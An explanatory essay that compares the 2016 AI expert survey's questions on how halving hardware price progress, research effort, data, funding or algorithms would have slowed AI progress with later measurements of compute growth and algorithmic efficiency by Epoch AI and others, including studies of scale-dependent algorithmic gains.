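# The 2016 AI survey question on halving hardware progress or research effort, compared with later evidence

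## What the survey asked about halved inputs, and the answers from 2016 to 2023

The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine learning researchers how fast their field was moving, what drove it and where it might lead. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and offered to pay them for completing a questionnaire that took about twelve minutes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

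Most of the questionnaire was about the future, but in one block the organisers asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade, roughly 2006 to 2016, if one of five inputs had been about half as large: researcher effort, the fall in hardware prices, training data, funding, or improvement in algorithms. The answers are judgements about causes by people who worked in the field. Respondents' median career length was six years, so at least half were judging a period that began before they entered the field.

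Grace had already compared two of these inputs, hardware and algorithms, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She looked at areas such as chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning, and concluded that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware.

### Hardware price, compute and the log scale

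Training an AI model means adjusting its internal numbers, and the model's compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Hardware price is the cost of a fixed amount of computation. A developer can use more compute because the price has fallen or because it spends more money, and measured compute growth, such as Epoch AI's, reflects both. The survey's hardware question was only about price.

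Algorithms are the design of the model and the procedure that trains it. A better algorithm can reach the same performance with less compute.

The hardware question also relies on a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so going from 1 to 10 is as long a step as going from 10 to 100. A 20-fold fall in price measures 1.30 on this scale (the base-10 logarithm of 20), and a 5-fold fall measures 0.70. The 5-fold fall is therefore 54% as large as the 20-fold fall, even though 5 is only a quarter of 20.

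### The five questions

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI is the survey's acronym) gives the question's wording. The organisers warned respondents that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept and told them to use it as they naturally would. Respondents then wrote, as a percentage, how much less progress they would have expected if the input had been halved.

In the question on researcher effort, respondents were to imagine half as much effort over the decade, for instance 500 researchers of the same quality instead of 1,000. In the funding question, they were to imagine half as much funding in both academic and industry laboratories, so that an average laboratory with $20 million a year would have had $10 million. In the training data question, they were to imagine half as much effort on making datasets larger and more available, which might have meant half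 as many datasets, or smaller or worse ones. In the algorithm question, they were to imagine half as much progress, with conceptual insights coming half as often.

For hardware, the organisers stated that the cost of computing hardware had fallen 20-fold in ten years and asked respondents to imagine a 5-fold fall instead. The price would then have halved about every 4.3 years rather than every 2.3, and by the end of the decade a dollar would have bought a quarter as much computation as it actually did. This is a large cut to describe as half, and it makes the raw answers hard to compare. A respondent who gave a higher number for hardware than for researchers was comparing a fourfold shortfall at the end of the decade with a twofold shortfall throughout it.

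The survey asked each respondent three of the five questions, chosen at random. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists 333 answers in total. If each person answered all three, those answers came from 111 people, under a third of the 352 who took part.

The question texts also contained worked examples, which may have anchored respondents' answers to the numbers in them. The examples for researchers were 50 (if progress is linear in the number of researchers) and 20. The examples for hardware were 75 (if progress is linear in computation per dollar, since 5 is 75% less than 20) and 20. The only example for the other three inputs was 20.

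| Input | Imagined change | Worked examples, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2016 (answers) | Median loss, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | half as much | 50 and 20 | 30% (71) | 25% |
| Hardware price | 5-fold fall instead of 20-fold | 75 and 20 | 50% (64) | 60% |
| Training data | half the effort on size and availability | 20 | 40% (71) | 50% |
| Funding | half as much | 20 | 40% (68) | 35% |
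| Algorithms | half as much progress | 20 | 50% (59) | 50% |

The printout includes no version of these questions without the examples, so the size of any anchoring effect is unknown. Anchoring would probably have raised the hardware answers relative to the algorithm answers, because only the hardware question included a high example. The two medians were equal, so if the examples had any effect, respondents' unprompted answers would probably have given algorithms somewhat more weight relative to hardware than the table suggests.

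Elsewhere in the same survey, answers differed with the wording of the question. The organisers asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that outdo humans at every task, and the median answer was 40 years. They asked others for the chance of this within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%.

### Where the results appeared, and how they changed

The input questions have received little attention. Grace and colleagues mention them in one line of the 2017 preprint, in a list of the survey's contents, but leave them out of the table of results. The medians and sample sizes come from AI Impacts' page on the survey. Grace compiled that page and notes there that the full group of authors has not vetted much of its analysis.

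AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with authors from the 2021 meetings of the same two conferences, and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the later medians in the table, but not how many answers each is based on. The medians for hardware and training data each rose by ten percentage points, those for researchers and funding each fell by five, and the median for algorithms did not change.

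Researchers changing their minds is not the only possible explanation for these shifts. The 2022 respondents were judging a later decade, which included most of the rise of deep learning. A five-point change in a median may also be noise, since the 2016 samples were around 65 people and the 2022 sample sizes are unstated. The wording of the hardware question changed slightly, from "the last 10 years" in 2016 to "the last n years" in the published 2022 text, so the 20-fold fall may cover a period longer or shorter than the decade in the other four questions. AI Impacts describes almost all of the 2022 questions as identical to those of 2016 but prints them without their worked examples, which leaves it unclear whether respondents still saw the examples.

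The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues and a response rate of 15%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). That report does not cover the input questions. Those results appear in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), as a box plot without numerical medians or sample sizes. According to the paper's text, respondents thought the smaller fall in hardware price would have reduced progress the most, and halved researcher effort and halved algorithmic progress the least. If so, algorithmic progress went from sharing first place with hardware in 2016 to sharing last place with researcher effort in 2023, while hardware has ranked at or near the top every time.

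AI Impacts ran the survey a fourth time in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace described the results as "coming soon".

### The weights that the answers imply

A respondent who says that halving an input would have reduced progress by 50% is judging how much that input mattered. Converting that judgment into a share of total progress requires assuming that the inputs' contributions add up and that hardware contributes in proportion to how far its price falls on a log scale.

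Under these assumptions the imagined cut leaves 54% of hardware's contribution in place and removes the remaining 46%. If hardware's share of all progress is *s*, the expected loss is 0.46 × *s*. Setting the loss equal to the 2016 median of 50% gives

*s* = 0.50 ÷ 0.463 = 1.08,

or 108% of all progress. For algorithms the cut is an exact half, so a loss of 50% implies a share of 0.50 ÷ 0.50, or 100%.

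The same arithmetic in reverse gives a maximum for each answer. A respondent who believed that cheap hardware had caused all of the decade's progress should have answered 46%, and one who believed the same of algorithms should have answered 50%. The median answers were at or above both maximums.

The comparison between the two inputs looks reasonable. The ratio of hardware to algorithms is 1.08 to 1, so algorithms contributed about 93% as much as hardware, which is within the range of 50 to 100% from Grace's 2013 report. The 2022 medians imply shares of 130% for hardware and 100% for algorithms, which puts algorithms at 77% of hardware, also within that range.

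The ratio depends on the scale, however. If progress is instead linear in computation per dollar, as in the survey's worked example, the imagined cut removes 75% of hardware's contribution, and a 50% loss implies a share of only 67%. Algorithms would then have mattered one and a half times as much as hardware. The hardware question includes both scales, the log scale in a parenthesis and the linear one in the example, and respondents could have reasoned with either.

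The 2016 shares cannot be parts of total progress on any of these readings, because those for hardware and algorithms alone add up to 208% on the log scale and 167% on the linear one. Counting training data in the same way, with half of its contribution removed, would add another 80%.

This calculation does not work for researchers and funding, because respondents imagined a lower level of these inputs throughout, rather than slower improvement as with hardware and algorithms. If progress follows a power of research effort, a 30% loss from halving the number of researchers implies an exponent of about one half, but it does not give a share of the total.

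### Why the shares exceed the whole

Disagreement between respondents cannot by itself explain the excess. Each person saw three of the five questions, so only about half of those who answered on hardware would also have answered on algorithms, and the medians come from overlapping but different groups. If the field were split into two camps, one crediting all progress to hardware and the other crediting it all to algorithms, nobody would have credited any to training data, but at least half of the respondents to the training data question gave 40% or more.

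A more promising explanation is that the effect of each input depends on the other. Halving either the length or the width of a rectangle halves its area, yet it makes no sense to ask what share of the area is due to the length. If AI progress is similarly the product of hardware improvement and algorithmic improvement, the imagined hardware cut reduces progress by 46% and the algorithm cut reduces it by 50%, very close to the 2016 medians. The same figures follow if progress is limited by whichever input is scarcer, provided the two were in balance to begin with. On either account, the answers can correctly sum to more than 100%, and it is a mistake to treat them as shares.

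Another possibility is that some inputs help to produce others. Funding pays for researchers, machines and datasets. Cheaper hardware lets researchers run more experiments, some of which lead to better algorithms. A respondent who thinks this way will count part of the algorithmic progress twice, under both hardware and algorithms. This is correct because the questions concern what would have happened without the input.

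This kind of overlap has to be extreme to match the numbers, though. Suppose that hardware and algorithms each contributed half of progress directly, and that half of the algorithmic progress depended on cheap hardware. The hardware cut would then reduce progress by about 35% and the algorithm cut by 25%, well short of the medians of 50%. To reach 46% and 50%, algorithms would have to be the only direct cause of progress, and every one of them would have to depend on cheap hardware. Some overlap is very likely, but it is hard to believe that it explains the whole excess.

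The organisers did not ask about both cuts at once, though such a question would have helped to separate these cases. With both inputs cut, a respondent should expect to lose 73% of progress if progress is a product of the two inputs, and all of it if the two median losses simply add.

The remaining explanation, for which there is some direct evidence, is that many respondents misread the questions or answered them loosely. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected for every input, and took this as a sign of possible misunderstanding. An answer of 100% means that halving a single input would have eliminated a decade of progress, which few researchers can have believed. They do not say what the misunderstanding might have been, but some respondents may have given the percentage of progress that would have remained, writing 100 for no difference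 and 80 for a loss of 20%. If the true median were below 50%, a minority of such answers would raise it towards 50%.

Respondents with no firm view, told to imagine half of an input, may also simply have written down half of the progress. That habit would produce the 2016 medians for hardware and algorithms, in which case we could learn little about either input from their near equality. The lower median for researchers is some evidence against this explanation, because the question explicitly gave 50 as the linear answer and the median response was still 30.

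The organisers developed the 2016 questions in interviews with machine learning researchers, and AI Impacts describes asking test respondents to think aloud as they answered. The organisers also invited a random subset of respondents to comment on how they had interpreted the input questions, but the published results include none of those comments. In 2023 the organisers excluded no answers to the input questions as invalid, so any zeros and hundreds that resulted from confusion remain in the reported distribution.

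In the 2023 answers, the losses were spread fairly evenly over the five inputs. Grace and colleagues argued in the 2024 preprint that this is evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. The argument has some force. If respondents had held that view, their answers for hardware should have been much higher than for the other inputs, but they were only somewhat higher.

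But an even spread would also appear if cheap hardware were the main cause and worked largely through the other inputs, or if many people had answered "half" to everything. The five cuts were also not equal in size. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the October 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, keeps the remark about the zeros and hundreds but omits the one about cheap computing.

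## Epoch AI's estimates of compute growth and algorithmic efficiency

The survey collected opinions about what had driven AI progress. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, has measured two of the possible drivers. Its researchers estimate how much compute developers used to train thousands of AI models, and compare older models with newer ones to estimate how much compute better algorithms save.

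### How fast compute has grown

Most papers do not state how much compute a training run took. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for 123 milestone systems and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute against publication date. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law (the observation that transistor density doubles roughly every two years). From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every six months, or about fourfold each year.

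In a 2024 update with three times as many estimates, Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A model counts as notable if, for instance, its paper has more than 1,000 citations or it set a record on a well-known benchmark. Compute for frontier models, those among the ten largest by compute at their release, grew 5.3-fold a year over the same period, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI recommended "4-5x/year" as a summary. Its *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, gives an estimate of fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

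### Price, spending and training time

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI found that for frontier models since 2018, the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. On a log scale, these account for about 41%, 33% and 27% of the growth in compute.

None of the three measures price. Nvidia's GB300 chip delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016 but costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so Epoch AI calculates that a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Only the increase in performance per dollar bears on the survey's hardware question.

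The survey's premise, a 20-fold fall in price over ten years, means 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. This was reasonable, since *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a rate that would compound to about 14-fold in a decade. Epoch AI estimates a faster rate since 2023, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying 49% more performance each year (90% interval 36 to 66%). Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024, as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

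If compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, while computation per dollar improved 1.3-fold and training time lengthened 1.53-fold, then spending on chips must have grown about 2.1-fold. On a log scale, cheaper hardware accounts for roughly 18% of the growth in compute, longer training for 30% and higher spending for 52%. Developers that rent chips by the hour also pay for longer training, so for them higher spending accounts for 82%. Epoch AI likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending.

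Direct estimates of cost fit this picture only loosely. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). If computation per dollar improved 1.3-fold a year, compute would have grown only 3.1-fold a year, so either computation per dollar improved faster than that or one of the estimates is off. The newer figures agree better. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, which, with the 49% annual improvement in computation per dollar, implies that compute is growing 5.2-fold a year, very near the measured rate.

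### Measuring algorithmic progress in language models

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure, because a model's published details do not include the quality of its algorithms. Researchers infer it from models that perform better than their size and training data would predict. The main estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Epoch AI.

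The researchers gathered data on more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and their own tests of 25 models. For 231 of these, they had all the data the method requires: the publication date, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training text, and a score on one of three standard text collections. Two of the collections come from Wikipedia, and the third is the older Penn Treebank. The score reflects how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment. Its logarithm is the model's loss, which is lower for better models.

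The starting point is a scaling law, a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 for predicting a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and its amount of training text *D*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *E* is the error that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the errors due to limited size and limited data. Ho and colleagues then added time. They multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a later model counts as larger, and as trained on more text, than it really is. If a 2022 model has a lower loss than a 2016 model with the same *N* and *D*, the fitted formula credits the difference to algorithms. (In their preferred version they dropped *E*, which their data could not pin down.)

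The central estimate for the exponent *b* is 0.040, and the logarithm of the data term falls by 0.036 a year, so the effective amount of data doubles every 0.040 ÷ 0.036 × ln 2 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. The same calculation for parameters gives about 12 years. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so the two growth rates add up, and effective compute doubles about every 8.7 months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that median rate, the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.7-fold each year.

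Neither of the two component rates individually differs significantly from zero, but their errors offset each other, so the combined rate is much more precise than either one. Epoch AI also compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best versions together gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

They also estimated the effect of the transformer, a 2017 model design that most language models now use. Compute would have to rise by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) to match its benefit. This factor, called the compute-equivalent gain, equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress at the average rate.

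### Effective compute

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a developer doubles its compute and adopts methods that need a third as much compute as before for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

Ho and colleagues calculated that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew 22-billion-fold, or by 10.3 orders of magnitude, with 6 coming from compute (58%) and 4.3 from algorithms (42%).

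Both factors extrapolate average rates over roughly nine and a half years, with a doubling every 7.8 months for algorithms and every 5.6 months for compute. Epoch AI did not observe even a 10,000-fold efficiency gain in its data, and it warns that some innovations may not help at every scale. Its preferred halving time of 8.4 months would give a gain of about 11,000-fold over the same years, but the share of algorithms on a log scale would fall only from 42% to 40%.

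### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A second way to divide the credit is by how much each improvement contributed to performance. The benefit of more compute depends on which algorithms a developer uses it with, so the Shapley method, from game theory, averages each improvement's contribution over every order in which the improvements could have arrived.

Suppose an old model scores 20 on some test. More compute alone would raise the score to 40, better algorithms alone to 30, and both together to 70. If compute comes first, it adds 20 points and algorithms then add 30. If algorithms come first, they add 10 points and compute then adds 40. Averaged over the two orders, compute adds 30 points and algorithms add 20, so compute gets 60% of the credit for the 50-point gain and algorithms get 40%.

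Shapley shares always add up to 100%, unlike the survey answers. In the same example, removing the extra compute would lose 40 of the 50 points (80%), and removing the better algorithms would lose 30 (60%). The survey asked about losses like these, though from halving an input rather than removing it, so its answers are not directly comparable with Shapley shares.

Ho and colleagues estimated that 60 to 95% of the gains in language models came from scale, meaning more parameters and more training text, and 5 to 40% from algorithms. The split depends on which models they compared. Algorithms account for 41% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 one, 19% between the same 2012 network and GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model, and only 5% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2. Ho and colleagues think algorithms' share fell mainly because spending on compute accelerated, since they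 found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed.

### A more even split in image recognition

The method came from an earlier study of image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, in which Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) applied it to models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25), about the same pace as in language models. They concluded that algorithms had been roughly as important as compute, a more even split than in language models.

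The split here also depends on the models compared. From AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the deep learning boom in image recognition, to ResNet-50, published in 2015, algorithms account for 65% of the improvement and compute for 35%. From AlexNet to a large vision transformer from 2020, algorithms and compute account for 44% each, and more training data for the remaining 12%.

The comparisons ending in 2015 and 2016 are most relevant to the survey because respondents had seen those models but not later ones. In both fields, algorithms account for a larger share of progress in these early comparisons than in most later ones. Researchers who rated algorithms highly in 2016 may have been right about progress in their own decade.

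Erdil and Besiroglu also explain why they did not use a simpler method from 2020, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much less compute newer models needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction, equivalent to the compute needed halving every 16 months. But the result depends on the accuracy chosen as the target, since old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute and may never reach a hard one. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a different target could change the estimated pace by a factor of about ten.

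### Limits of the estimates, and later revisions

The 2024 language-model study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later fine-tuning and prompting techniques, which can greatly improve performance on practical tasks. It measures how well models predict text from three collections, not skills such as programming or mathematics.

It also counts better training data as algorithmic progress, because the formula includes the amount of text but not its quality. Some of the measured gain therefore belongs under the survey's separate question on training data, not the one on algorithms. Compute and algorithms also improved at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

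Epoch AI has not formally replaced the 2024 rate, but its later estimates are higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho, the study's first author, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter article that presents Ho's own views. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, had found a bug in the study's code, but it made little difference to the results. A recalculation with updated data left the central estimate at about threefold a year but widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. Whitfill had also objected to the assumption that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any given time. Ho accepts that without this assumption, growth might be up to nine times slower.

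Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a method that avoids the old text collections. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much the score rises with compute alone, and they attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold each year. This estimate is very uncertain because one Llama family implies a fourfold fall and another a 20-fold fall, and the full range runs from no fall to 50-fold.

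In the February article, Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, this time including the stages after pre-training. Epoch AI's running list of its work, *AI software progress*, contains no newer overall rate. Other researchers still use lower rates. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four published estimates into about 2.5-fold a year, giving most weight to the compute needed to run models rather than train them. Tadepalli noted that the sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

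### The survey's cuts applied to the measurements

The survey's imagined cuts can be applied to the effective compute figures. Halving the growth of compute on a log scale would turn a million-fold rise into a thousand-fold one, removing 3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, or 29%. Halving algorithmic progress in the same way would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a gain of about 150-fold, removing 21% of the total.

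The second calculation matches the survey's algorithm question, but the first matches none of its questions, because the hardware question was about price. If prices had fallen only 5-fold, with unchanged spending, developers would have ended the decade with a quarter of the compute, a reduction of 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about 6% of the total. The median answer to both the hardware and algorithm questions in 2016 was 50%.

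These percentages are for 2014 to 2023, which shares only two years with the decade the survey asked about, 2006 to 2016. The growth rates of Sevilla and colleagues allow a rough reconstruction of the earlier period. Four years of doubling every 20 months, followed by six years of doubling every 5.3 months (their estimate for 2010 to 2016), give a 60,000-fold rise in compute, or 4.8 orders of magnitude. The 20-fold fall in price would account for 27% of those orders of magnitude, a larger share than in recent years. Neither of the two studies of algorithms covers years before 2012, so the reconstruction in the table assumes the later rate of one halving every 8.4 months for the whole decade. The last two columns combine the current fivefold growth in compute with Epoch AI's higher estimates for algorithms.

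| Imagined cut | 2014–2023 | 2006–2016, reconstructed | Recent, algorithms 6-fold a year | Recent, algorithms 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute halved on a log scale | 29% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Algorithmic progress halved on a log scale | 21% | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| 5-fold fall in hardware price instead of 20-fold, same spending | 6% | 7% | 4% | 4% |

The choice of period and rate matters little for hardware. Even if algorithms had not improved between 2006 and 2016, the smaller fall in price would have reduced the growth in effective compute by only about an eighth.

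The assumption about spending matters more. Higher hardware prices might have led developers to spend less, and if they had cut their spending to a quarter, the loss would have doubled from 6% to 12%. But they might equally have spent more to compensate.

All of these figures also rest on the assumption that progress is proportional to the logarithm of effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues found some support for this, as their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. But the survey let respondents define progress for themselves, and other definitions give very different losses. Ho, Denain and colleagues also matched their score to the time horizon, a measure from the testing organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI model can complete. One extra point on the score multiplies the time horizon by about 40. At the recent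 pace of 0.55 points a year, three years of progress would lengthen it about 440-fold. If the gain in the score were 6% smaller, the time horizon would lengthen only about 310-fold, leaving it 30% shorter. A 29% smaller gain would leave it 83% shorter. A respondent who thought of progress in this way could have given a high answer on hardware without overestimating how much cheap computing contributed to effective compute.

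## Whether algorithmic gains depend on compute

The calculations above cut either compute or algorithmic progress and left the other unchanged. They assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists compute and algorithmic progress as separate inputs.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has cast doubt on this assumption. Some algorithmic improvements seem to save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. If so, a developer with less compute would also benefit less from its algorithms.

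### Testing improvements one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for Epoch AI's 22,000-fold estimate by experiment. In a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most components made little difference. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) earlier in each layer. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters saved a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order saved one of 1.44. Changes to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are at each stage of training, saved less than 5%.

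The savings also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before 2017. Multiplying the gains from separate tests of each change predicts a 21.7-fold advantage for the transformer, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern design than in its original one, so separate tests exaggerate how much its replacement contributes. Even after they added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, the total at this scale stayed below 100-fold.

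### Two changes that matter more at scale

Gundlach and colleagues next varied the amount of compute, training LSTMs and transformers at many sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, while a transformer can refer back directly to any earlier word. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

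This growing advantage comes mainly from the transformer design itself. When the researchers undid four later refinements, the early-style transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate as the modern one.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on size, so that a tenfold larger budget would go to a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, an approach known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Following the older advice wasted little compute at moderate budgets and much more at large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from published formulas, assuming developers had followed the advice of the time.

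They then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to the transformer reduces the compute needed 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold, and everything else 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the gain on a log scale. In a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in a decade.

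### A long extrapolation from one baseline

The 3,360-fold total is much less certain than the experiments behind it. Anson Ho, writing in the Epoch AI newsletter about an earlier version of the paper, objected that it extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis, a 25% change in the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes would put the total anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

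The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues did test a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than their single-layer version.

Other evidence suggests that the 88% share is too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰.

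Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline. Suppose developers train mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year but invent nothing new. Their algorithms appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's existing advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. They show no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, since their advantage over it stays at a factor of two. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind.

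Ho accepts that scale dependence probably explains a large share of the measured gains, but thinks better training data was also important. Capabilities had continued to improve over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily than scale dependence does.

### Whitfill's correction

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes a separate criticism of Ho and colleagues' formula, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good algorithms. Whitfill points out that laboratories choose how much text to train on partly based on how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with excellent algorithms might stop at a modest dataset because its model is already ahead, while a weaker one trains on far more text for a similar result. The formula would then underestimate the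 benefit of extra text and attribute too much of the improvement over time to algorithms.

Whitfill uses the exponent for training text to estimate the possible error in the rate of algorithmic progress. This exponent was 0.040 in Ho and colleagues' fit but about 0.37 in experiments that kept the algorithm fixed. The estimated rate is inversely proportional to the exponent, so it may be about nine times too high. Gundlach and colleagues describe the correction as about an order of magnitude, but it applies to the yearly rate on a log scale, not to the total gain. Slowing the rate ninefold would reduce a total gain of 22,000-fold to about threefold, whereas dividing the total by nine would leave about 2,400-fold.

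A threefold gain is hard to believe, since the transformer beat the LSTM by up to 29-fold in small experiments. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best algorithms, the formula underestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, with true progress of 45% a year, the method gave 93% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5.

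### Estimates from 2026

Two newer studies use different data. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train the best-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold.

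Mertens and colleagues treat compute and algorithms as separate, so their study doesn't test whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. Their results still imply a large role for compute. If shared progress is the only algorithmic progress counted in effective compute, halving the growth of compute on a log scale would reduce the growth of effective compute by about 40%, compared with the 29% calculated from Epoch AI's figures.

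Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), examines a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. With model size and dataset held constant, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The competition's techniques worked about as well at 124 million parameters as at 1.5 billion, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. This fits the earlier finding that most improvements do not depend on scale, though a few major ones do.

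### The counterfactual with scale-dependent gains

These results change the earlier calculation of how much progress would have been lost if compute growth had been halved. Combining the million-fold rise in compute (6 orders of magnitude) with Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360-fold algorithmic gain (3.5 orders) gives a rise in effective compute of 9.5 orders. If algorithmic gains don't depend on compute, halving compute growth removes 3 of those 9.5 orders, or 31%.

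Now suppose that the scale-dependent part of the gain, 88% of 3.5 or 3.1 orders, grows as a power of compute and starts from nothing at the beginning of the period. Halving compute growth on a log scale then halves this part too. The loss is

(3 + 1.55) ÷ 9.5 = 48%.

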